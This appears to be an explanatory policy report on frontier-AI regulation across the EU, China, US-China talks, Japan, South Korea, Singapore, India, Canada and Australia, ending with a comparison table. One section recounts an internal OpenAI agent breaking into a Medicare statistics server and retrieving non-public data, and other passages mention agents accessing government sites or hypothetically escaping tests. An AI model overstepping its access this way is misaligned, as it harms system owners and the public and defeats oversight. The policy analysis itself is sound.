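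By early December the Commission had announced no plan to toughen the duties on frontier developers. In practice it had chosen to use its existing powers while seeking an international agreement. This approach avoids reopening a law the EU had just amended, and it puts off the question of cost. It also makes the OpenAI and Anthropic cases more important, because if the Commission concludes that the Act doesn't cover testing inside a company, it will be much harder for it to keep saying that the existing law is enough.

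### Is the Act already out of date?

Some of the law's supporters think it needs updating. Valérie Hayer, a French member of the European Parliament, said legislators couldn't have imagined in 2024 what AI can do now. They wrote the Act before agents could carry out long tasks with little supervision and companies handed much of their research to AI. Gabriele Mazzini, one of the Act's main authors, has called its implementation disappointing.

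The duties on frontier models have probably aged better than the rest of the law, because an obligation to assess and reduce the risk of losing control applies to agents as well as chatbots, and the code of practice can supply the technical detail. The exemption for testing is the more serious weakness.

Another argument for the Act is that it binds American frontier developers across a large market. Its defenders call it the only regime that does so, which is slightly too strong because California and New York also have binding rules for these companies. Those state rules mainly require disclosure, whereas the Commission can evaluate a model itself and keep it out of a market of 27 countries.

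Like Britain, the Commission cannot stop a company from training a model abroad, and a developer could respond to its rules by launching later in Europe. Bertuzzi expects delays of a few weeks as companies complete their compliance work. That may be acceptable if it leads to better testing. A long ban on a leading model would do much more harm, because European businesses rely heavily on American AI. Virkkunen has said that Europe's most important task is to speed up work on its own models. Until those models can replace American ones, the Commission can credibly threaten fines, but it will have good reason to hesitate before blocking a model that European companies use every day.

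## How does China combine AI controls with rapid development, and what has it agreed with Washington?

China had binding rules for public AI services a year before the EU's AI Act came into force. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The government also funds the industry, pushes factories to use AI and lets developers publish powerful models such as Kimi K3 for anyone to download. The rules mainly control what a chatbot can show the public and largely leave research inside companies alone, so they conflict less with rapid development than you might expect. This also means Beijing may know less about dangerous experiments in Chinese laboratories than its reputation for control suggests. That is a problem for the incident channel it agreed with Washington in September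 2026.

### What a company must do before it launches a chatbot

China's main AI rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also assess its security and file details of its algorithm with the regulator.

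A technical standard from 2024 describes the assessment. A company compiles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, most of them about illegal content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and individual rights. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a separate set that it ought to answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history. The second limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that won't discuss politics at all, so even the censorship rules make some allowance for usability.

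Registration continued in 2026. According to headlines carried by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, Shanghai announced three newly registered services in June and two more in September, and Beijing announced two in July.

Separate rules for companion chatbots and other human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC's draft, published in December 2025, would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide. Children would have needed a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship.

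These controls do little about the dangers that worry Britain's AISI. A model could pass the 2024 tests without anyone measuring whether it can break into a computer network. The 2023 measures also exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, a gap much like the AI Act's exemption for testing. And registering a chatbot in Shanghai has little effect on an open-weight model once people abroad have downloaded it.

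### Many regulators and no testing institute

The CAC has recently shown interest in these wider risks. It has called for oversight of how models behave, ways to trace them, safety testing, and safeguards against system vulnerabilities and loss of control, according to a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo by Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher. AISI or the European Commission would ask for similar measures, but a call from a regulator is weaker than a legal duty with a deadline and a penalty.

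Several agencies would have to carry it out, because oversight of AI is divided among bodies including the CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy. Lee and Hedlin point out that some of these agencies lack technical capacity, while many of the best specialists work at research institutes outside government. Those specialists have no authority to demand a company's most advanced model, read its internal logs or make it change anything.

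Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. It gives foreign researchers and officials someone to talk to, but it is a network of existing bodies and has no regulatory power.

China could create a single institute with authority over companies, since its government faces none of the obstacles that a safety bill meets in Congress. The most likely reason it hasn't is that a new body would take work and influence from agencies that already regulate the industry, some of which are also responsible for helping it grow. The government may also see little need for an institute while it can send officials to a company.

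Lee and Hedlin write that representatives of the CAC and the NDRC have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss possibly limiting the release of the most advanced models. If true, this would be the closest Chinese equivalent of the American interventions over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The only evidence is one sentence in an opinion article, which gives no source, date or company names, and there is no sign that any laboratory has held back a model as a result.

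Two other developments make the claim more plausible. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reported on 4 December that Beijing had proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. The Chinese developer Z.ai and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI are preparing a framework for deciding how to release open models. They would publish a safe model in full ("green"), release one that needs more care in stages, with access for vetted researchers ("yellow"), and hold back one in the highest category pending a review ("red").

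Even if the visits happened, safety may not have been the only motive. Officials might want to limit an open release to keep criminals from misusing the model or to keep American companies from learning from it, and export controls would serve both purposes.

### Why Beijing wants control and growth

Political control best explains the content rules. The party already censors newspapers and social media, so it was unlikely to exempt software that writes. The same concern probably helps explain Beijing's interest in the risk of losing control of AI, since a government that tolerates no rival centre of power has reason to dislike a system that officials can't switch off. In Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*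 (2026).

China's industrial policy, by contrast, promotes rapid AI development. An industry ministry official put the sector's size at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $180 billion) and said it had over 6,600 companies, according to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*. The share of large manufacturers using AI had passed 30 per cent since the government began a campaign to bring it into factories at the end of 2025. The ministry also promised to keep supporting work on chips and algorithms and to use a state AI fund to attract private investment. Because the ministry promotes the industry, its figures may be overstated, but there is little doubt that growth is a priority for it. The ministry is also one of the bodies that would have to enforce tougher safety rules.

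China trails the United States in AI, which gives Beijing another reason to keep testing duties light. On 16 November the Trump administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, which had let them get around the controls on direct sales. Gulf News noted reports that the latest restrictions had slowed the development of some Chinese models. Alibaba is training the next version of its Qwen model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. A long wait before release would be hardest on laboratories that are already short of computing power.

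Beijing also wants standing among developing countries. Its open models help because a university or ministry in a poorer country can use them without paying an American company or asking its permission. In September, a reporter asked whether talks with Washington were a sufficient framework for governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

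### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their governments took up AI safety through trade talks. On 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit began, economic officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue.

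The White House published the outcome on 25 September and China's State Council did so the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both texts. In substance, both describe a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents.

The American and Chinese accounts differ mostly in wording. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The State Council's text refers to "AI" throughout. The next exchange is due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

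The incident channel is also less settled than the announcements implied. In September, both governments wrote that they had agreed to establish it. By November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to "explore" a mechanism for sharing information about serious incidents, and said its scope and operation were still unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

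### What followed in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in evaluating and testing advanced models before release, although the US administration's own testing centre had stopped publishing its results.

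The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

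China's account was more general. Its foreign ministry wrote that both countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control, but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech site also raised the question of whether a human has been involved if a commander approves a whole operation and software then picks each target. Bessent didn't say, though the answer determines how much the promise means.

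President Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more, since armies already use AI to recognise objects in drone footage and assess threats, but the nuclear understanding named a specific decision. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's account in writing, the agreement is best treated as a shared sentiment that Washington has described more strongly than Beijing has.

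It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met again in November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported from Taiwan that the two sides had discussed the agenda and participants online and in person, and had confirmed the next round for 27 November. That was the Friday after Thanksgiving, an awkward date for American officials. By 4 December, no report had emerged that the round had taken place or been postponed.

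A working meeting could have taken place without publicity. The September round became public through a commerce ministry briefing that gave almost no detail. The White House could also argue that the leaders' talks in Shenzhen counted as the promised exchange. But both governments wanted to show progress before Miami and had good reason to announce a new result, so if a meeting did happen, it probably produced little they were ready to publish.

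### What each government knows about its own laboratories

A government can only report incidents it knows about. Lee and Hedlin consider this the more urgent problem, because the leading companies in both countries don't reliably give their governments the information an incident channel would need. If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese laboratory and broke into an American hospital's network, for example, Beijing could alert Washington only if it knew about the escape.

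First, someone at the laboratory has to notice what the agent did. It may have acted within a few minutes, among thousands of other test runs, and if someone else is running an open-weight model, the developer may never find out.

The laboratory then has to tell its government. Rules in force since November 2025 require network operators in China to report significant cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour. The rules target breaches and outages that do harm in China, so a laboratory could plausibly argue that they don't cover an intrusion abroad or an escape that did no damage. It would also have a strong motive to say nothing if officials might halt its next release.

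An American company would be even freer to stay silent. No federal law makes AI developers report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and Lee and Hedlin note that the White House Accord doesn't require its signatories to notify a regulator either. California's incident reports go to the state, and Anthropic's reporting promise over Fable 5 binds only Anthropic.

The report next has to reach whoever runs the channel. In Washington, the Treasury leads the dialogue, the testers work at CAISSI, and Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is developing the government's incident-reporting procedures. In Beijing, a warning might arrive at the CAC or the industry ministry, which would then have to pass it to the trade officials who handle the talks with Washington. An official who doesn't understand the technical details could easily mistake a serious warning for a routine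 hack.

After that, the government has to decide to tell its rival. A useful warning about the hospital would have to describe what the agent could do and how it got in, which a foreign intelligence service would also want to know. It would amount to admitting that a Chinese company had attacked an American hospital. Without an agreed threshold for sending an alert, officials could always find a reason to wait.

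Finally, the Americans would have to believe the warning. They couldn't inspect the laboratory, so they couldn't easily tell an accident from a state operation that Beijing was passing off as one. They would learn even less from silence, which could mean that nothing had happened, that the Chinese government didn't know, or that it knew and had chosen not to say.

The channel could still be useful if the country under attack makes the first call. The Americans could ask whether Beijing had ordered the intrusion, and Chinese officials could then question the laboratory. A government can investigate a known attack much more easily than it can discover an unknown one, and a quick answer might prevent retaliation for an accident. This fits Bessent's stated aim of avoiding misunderstandings. But the call would not give early warning, because the damage would already be under way.

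Better warnings depend on domestic reform. Lee and Hedlin want Washington to require testing of the most advanced models and to have an industry association or government agency choose and pay the auditors. In China, they propose that the CAC set the reporting rules, technical bodies develop the tests, and the NDRC assess the economic effects. They also suggest that Beijing copy the American task force and review the government's whole role. Gilad Abiri similarly argued in a 24 November commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

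That would be a sensible subject for the dialogue, because neither side would have to reveal secrets or accept foreign inspectors. Each would write its own rules and compare them with the other's. Companies that fear falling behind foreign rivals would also find it harder to object to the rules if those rivals faced similar duties.

### Rivalry and narrow deals

Sceptics of any deal have plenty of evidence. The new chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the next day China threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. VOA reported that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit. Each government thinks it would lose out if the other evaded an agreed slowdown, and neither can reliably check whether the other is complying.

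Beijing may also value the talks mainly as a way to limit American export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China badly needs to stop the controls from escalating and sees Trump as its best option, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If she is right, a friendly conversation about AI risk helps Xi keep Trump on his side while giving up little, and his willingness to talk is weak evidence of what he would concede.

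Talks between the two armed forces are the best evidence that narrow deals can survive this rivalry. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November. From 18 to 20 November, just after the new chip restrictions, a maritime working group met in Shanghai to discuss how to avoid unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two sides compete for military power in the western Pacific, but neither wants a collision to start a war. Even in this area, work on a memorandum to prevent accidents has been slow because Trump administration officials disagree about it.

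Dangerous AI experiments are harder to detect than naval incidents. When two warships come too close, both crews see it and both navies know within hours, whereas a dangerous AI experiment takes place inside a private company, possibly without any official in either country knowing. The naval comparison supports a hotline for attacks that cross a border, because the victim can at least see the damage. It gives much less support to an agreement on how companies develop their models, which would require some way of checking what happens inside those companies.

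Shared danger seems to make some agreements possible, but those reached so far place no obligations on the companies. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the test was whether the two sides could turn their leaders' agreements into working arrangements. For the AI channel, that would mean a named office in each capital and a written threshold for using the channel. The governments had announced neither by early December. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a new tariff dispute could easily interrupt both.

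## What have Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Canada and Australia chosen?

Almost all leading frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, so these six governments mostly deal with models built abroad. All six have a safety institute, but they differ over how much more to do. South Korea has a law with duties for the most powerful models, although its government thought in January 2026 that no existing model was powerful enough for those duties to apply. Australia's position changed most during the year. It had just decided against a dedicated AI law, but after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website, it promised by November to create a regulator that could punish developers.

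### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes guides to evaluating models and takes part in joint tests with counterparts abroad. The AI law that parliament passed in May 2025 didn't give the institute regulatory powers. The law sets out principles, puts the prime minister in charge of a strategy headquarters, requires a national plan and asks companies to cooperate. Officials can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the law sets no fines for ignoring the advice.

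The Cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan under this law in December 2025 and was already revising it six months later. Officials were concerned about cyberattacks using models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to WAM's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (2026). The new version, which the Cabinet approved on 14 July, calls for substantially expanding the institute's capabilities with help from foreign governments and AI developers, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks* reports that the government also hopes this cooperation will bring early access to new models. Japan has no legal right to that access, so a developer could refuse it, as Anthropic reportedly refused Britain's AISI.

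Most of Japan's new money goes to building AI. The economy ministry's budget for the year from April 2026 set aside 387.3 billion yen (about $2.5 billion) for Japanese models, data infrastructure and AI that runs robots and machinery, according to Verdict's *Japan allocates $7.9bn for advanced chips and AI*. News On Japan's *Japan Approves 10 Billion Yen in Emergency Cybersecurity Funding* (2026) reported that in November the government approved another 10 billion yen to check its own computer systems for weaknesses and upgrade security equipment.

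The revised plan also aims to keep Japan from depending too much on any one country or company. By late November the government was preparing to declare that it aims to become an AI nation after the United States and China, according to the headline of *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). Japan is interested in safety, but mostly in cyber defence, and it ranks safety below industrial policy.

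### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It imposes safety duties for frontier models, as the European Union had done since August 2025, although South Korean officials called theirs a world first. The Act also covers "high-impact" uses of AI in areas such as energy, transport and finance, and requires companies to label AI-generated content.

The duties on large models depend on technical thresholds, including the amount of computing used in training. A company whose model meets them must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life and be ready to respond to incidents. When the law took effect, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Developers have released much stronger models since, so that judgment may be out of date.

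The penalties are also mild. For at least a year the science ministry will not investigate or punish companies, and officials said they might extend this grace period depending on international standards and the market. After that, a company that ignores an order to correct a problem can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,300). The EU can fine a model developer hundreds of times as much.

The duty to appoint a local representative is more useful for dealing with foreign companies. It applies to companies with worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $681 million), Korean sales of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in South Korea. OpenAI and Google both qualified in January, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). Korean officials therefore have someone in the country to contact if an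 American model causes problems.

Small Korean companies have complained most about the Act. In a survey of 101 AI start-ups by the Startup Alliance, an industry group, 98 per cent had no system for complying with it, and nearly half said they were unfamiliar with its details. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, suggests that politicians rushed to be first after Seoul hosted the 2024 AI summit. But the complaints are mainly about vague rules on high-impact uses, so they are not a reason to weaken duties that could only apply to the largest developers.

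The ministry says the law is mainly meant to help the industry grow. The Act gives South Korea's safety institute a statutory basis and provides for research funding, training and support for start-ups. Amendments in force since 21 July direct public bodies to give priority to considering AI products and services, and provide help for people who struggle to use AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). These first changes to the law promote the use of AI and do not address frontier safety.

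### Singapore

Singapore turned a research centre at Nanyang Technological University into its AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute has about A$11 million a year, according to Australia's ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making. That is more than Australia gives its own institute, although Australia has over four times as many people.

Singapore has no law specifically for frontier AI developers and prefers testing and voluntary guidance. In January 2026 it published a framework advising companies that use AI agents to limit what an agent can access and to make a person accountable for what it does.

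Singapore's testers have also helped to lead joint exercises with other institutes. These checked how models work in different languages and whether agents leak data, enable fraud or create cyber threats, according to the *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute. The language tests matter to Singapore, which has four official languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay.

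Singapore is also a convenient place for American and Chinese researchers to meet. In April 2025 it hosted a conference where scientists from leading American companies and Chinese universities, among others, drew up a shared list of research priorities, known as the Singapore Consensus. The list covers how to measure a model's risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them once they are in use. The document is weak evidence that the two countries are close to a deal, because researchers can agree on what to study without committing their governments to anything. But it gives the governments technical material to work from if they ever want a deal.

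Singapore trades heavily with both countries, which probably explains why it prefers hosting them to criticising them. But it has become a little more outspoken. On 21 September 2026, it joined Australia and other states in backing a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

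### India

India announced its safety institute in January 2025 and built it on existing universities and research bodies, with a central hub to coordinate them. The government has funded projects on detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and auditing algorithms. This approach uses India's strong engineering schools at low cost. It is less suited to testing an unreleased American model, because a developer would want to share the model with a single secure body that has vetted staff.

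The Indian government's priority is giving people access to AI. Its IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024 with more than 100 billion rupees over five years, subsidises computing power for researchers and start-ups and supports models that work in Indian languages. In official guidelines in November 2025, the government concluded that existing laws could handle most risks and that India did not need a separate AI law for now.

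India regulates some uses of AI. In February 2026, the month New Delhi hosted the global AI summit, new rules required online platforms to label AI-generated content. Like China's labelling rules, they do little about frontier risks.

India has decent reasons for these priorities. If AI can help a village clinic that has no doctor, delaying it hurts patients in ways that people in richer countries may not notice, and India has no more control than Britain over how developers abroad train their models. But India is also putting many public services online, which gives attackers and misbehaving AI agents more to break into. As that continues, it will be harder to treat access and security as separate subjects.

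### Canada

Canada launched its safety institute inside its industry department in November 2024. The institute has C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the annual budget Britain's AISI had before its latest increase. It pays for outside research as well as work by government scientists.

Canada tried to legislate before most other countries. A 2022 government bill would have placed duties on companies behind high-impact AI systems, but it died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025. Mark Carney replaced him that March, and Carney's AI minister soon said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits.

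Carney has been more ambitious abroad. At Davos in January 2026 he urged middle powers, countries with considerable influence but less power than the United States or China, to act together instead of each bargaining alone with the great powers. He mentioned AI as one area where like-minded democracies should cooperate, to avoid having to choose between a dominant state and a few giant technology companies. Trump's tariffs and his talk of making Canada the 51st state had given Canadians reason to listen. Carney's argument is mainly about sovereignty, and it will benefit safety only if the countries involved decide to work on safety.

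In May 2026 Canada's institute signed an agreement with Australia's, which also signed one with Britain's. The partners share testing methods, expertise and information about the risks of advanced models. This lets a small institute avoid repeating another's work, but it doesn't give Canada or Australia the right to see a new model.

### Australia before the Medicare breach

In December 2025 the Australian government abandoned a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and chose to rely on existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared this to regulating drones with road rules, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School preferred the government's approach of looking for gaps in the law, because AI has so many uses.

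Australia's government created an AI Safety Institute, which opened in early 2026. It received A$29.9 million over four years, including only A$3.5 million in its first financial year, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. The institute is part of the industry department and can advise regulators but has no powers of its own.

Its first work was quite ambitious for that sum. In a July speech, *AI Safety Forum*, assistant technology minister Andrew Charlton said it had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. It was also studying how AI agents from many companies interact. For example, a false or malicious instruction could spread from agent to agent even if each company had set up its own agent properly. The national science agency, CSIRO, is leading a second project on how people can check the work of very capable systems.

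The first promise of legislation also came in July, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up an Office of AI in his own department and announced national standards that would become law in early 2027. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, described standards that were mostly about data centres, which would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently. The government also promised to protect artists' copyright. In his speech, Charlton still defended leaving AI safety to existing regulators. The breach therefore can't be why Australia decided to legislate, but it is probably why the planned law now covers dangerous models as well as data centres.

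### How an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare website

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public product was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public page without a password. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of the site's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

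Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day account of what happened next, drawn from government emails and text messages released to Parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing old agent runs after the Hugging Face breach. It took another 29 days to tell Australia. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and didn't mention it. The company later said that Altman hadn't known. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency behind Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.

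The government was slow too. Staff saw the email the following afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. They rated the incident's impact as low. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. That afternoon a ministerial adviser had asked whether anyone had involved the institute, and was told no one had. The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI to keep the breach quiet until both sides agreed to announce it.

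So the delay had three parts. For up to 54 days OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, for about a month it knew and said nothing, and for nine days Australian officials were slow to pass the news on within government. A law that requires quick reporting would deal with the second part. It would do little about the first unless it also made companies monitor their agents closely, and officials could fix the third without a law.

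### From an apology to a promised law

Albanese made the breach public in late September. On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney. Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to establish more facts before telling anyone, and had learned that it was better to report early with partial information.

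He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, which suggests weaknesses in Australia's defences as well as at the company. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and that the company had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents.

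OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* noted that both were waiting for approval of large Australian data centres where they would be the main customers. That gave them a reason to be agreeable, and a reporting duty is also one of the cheaper rules a developer could face. But whatever his motive, Kwon made a sensible argument that companies had to invent their own standard for what to disclose, and that elected representatives ought to set it.

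The committee, which had members from both main parties, wrote to Albanese on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The condition would not give Australia early access to models trained in other countries, where most companies train theirs.

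The government responded on 10 November with a broader plan. Frontier companies operating in Australia would have to meet safety and security requirements, allow independent checks of their models and report cyber incidents rapidly. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a new regulator could fine companies that refused, while the AI Safety Institute would do the testing. This would keep the institute's scientists separate from the officials who enforce the rules.

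The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an internal review, including one to consider changes to criminal law. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm after the company failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. Hacking laws usually require that a person meant to break in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to in June. The new offence would avoid that problem, though its reach would depend heavily on what counts as "reasonable steps". The government has so far agreed only to study the idea. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

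The committee's final report followed with 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. Evaluators would have nearly the same access to a company's systems as an employee. Companies that train models abroad could meet the same requirement through safety institutes in other countries. Regulators could not fine a company using what it is forced to report about unauthorised activity, but they could investigate independently and penalise it on other evidence. This protection will annoy people who want OpenAI punished, but without it a company would have a good reason not to investigate its agents' actions too closely.

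None of this is law yet. The government expected to give more details by the end of 2026 and to put a bill to Parliament in 2027. It also wants AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because it thinks their presence would give it more influence over them. Wanting to attract them gives it a reason to regulate them lightly.

Staffing may be a bigger problem. The institute's original budget averages about A$7.5 million a year, which is small for an organisation meant to check the world's most advanced models for a regulator. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers would come from. The committee recommended more funding, and the law will not achieve much without that money.

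### Who tests, who legislates and who waits

Singapore, Japan and Canada have mainly chosen testing and research. Japan also has an AI law, but grouping it with the countries that legislate would be misleading because the law imposes no real duty on frontier developers. Canada doesn't fit this group perfectly, because its prime minister talks more about alliances than about testing and its AI safety institute is small.

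South Korea is the only one of the six countries with a frontier safety law in force, though Australia has promised to legislate. No frontier model fell under South Korea's law when it took effect, and officials may extend the grace period if international standards are slow to develop, so South Korea is partly waiting for other countries. Until Australia passes its bill, it belongs with the countries that test models, and it still relies on OpenAI's promise to report the next breach sooner.

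India comes closest to waiting for Washington and Beijing, since it has neither binding safety duties for frontier developers nor an institute designed to test their unreleased models. But there is little sign that it would act if Trump and Xi reached an agreement on AI safety. Its government has put cheap computing power and Indian-language models first, and an agreement wouldn't necessarily change that.

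## What explains the differences between governments?

By December 2026, officials in every major capital had heard about the same escaped AI agents and the same warnings from company insiders, yet their policies differed widely. The table rates six governments as of early that month. The ratings are rough judgements of how the governments compare, and "unclear" means too little is public to judge.

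| Government | Money and staff | Access to models | Published findings | Binding duties | Enforcement | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Low: $10m a year, no permanent director | High: early access by agreement | Low: stopped in June 2026 | Low: voluntary promises | Medium: export controls took a model offline | Medium: AI dialogue with China |
| Britain | High: £66m a year, plus £120m | High: by agreement, one reported refusal | High: tests of over 30 systems | Low: no frontier law | Low: no frontier law to enforce | Medium: seeking a G20 agreement |
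| European Union | Medium: about 40 in the safety unit | Medium: legal power, little used | Unclear | High: duties on frontier developers | Medium: formal requests, no fines | Low: no new agreement |
| China | Unclear: no single institute | Medium: checks before launch, mainly on content | Unclear | Medium: mainly on content | Medium: public services must register | Medium: AI dialogue with the US |
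| Australia | Low: about A$7.5m a year | Medium: testing under way, no legal right | Unclear | Low: law promised for 2027 | Low: no regulator yet | Medium: testing pacts with Britain and Canada |
| South Korea | Unclear | Low: companies assess their own models | Unclear | Medium: law in force, no model covered in January | Low: grace period | Low: hosted the 2024 summit |

Britain is strong on testing and weak on law, and the EU is nearly the reverse. The United States rates higher than Britain on enforcement because it took Fable 5 offline, although neither country has a statute on frontier AI. The two differences to explain are therefore how much effort a government makes and whether it is willing to bind companies.

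### Where the frontier companies are

A government with frontier companies at home has more to lose from strict rules, including tax revenue, investment and a military advantage. If these stakes decided policy, the United States and China would regulate their companies least, and countries without such companies would be the strictest. The US federal government and the EU both fit this pattern, as Mistral is the EU's only notable frontier developer.

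China fits this explanation only in part, because it has strong developers but also binding rules, though those rules mostly don't apply to research. California fits less well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so the state has more to lose than any other, yet it passed SB 53 while Congress passed nothing. India, Japan and Singapore also fit poorly, because they have no leading frontier company to protect and still place no real duties on frontier developers.

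Having no frontier companies can even make a government more cautious, because it may hope to attract some, as Australia does.

Location is better at explaining what a government can do. Washington could cut off Fable 5 for users worldwide with one letter because Anthropic is an American company. Canberra can set conditions only for companies that want to operate in Australia.

### Does public worry lead to stricter rules?

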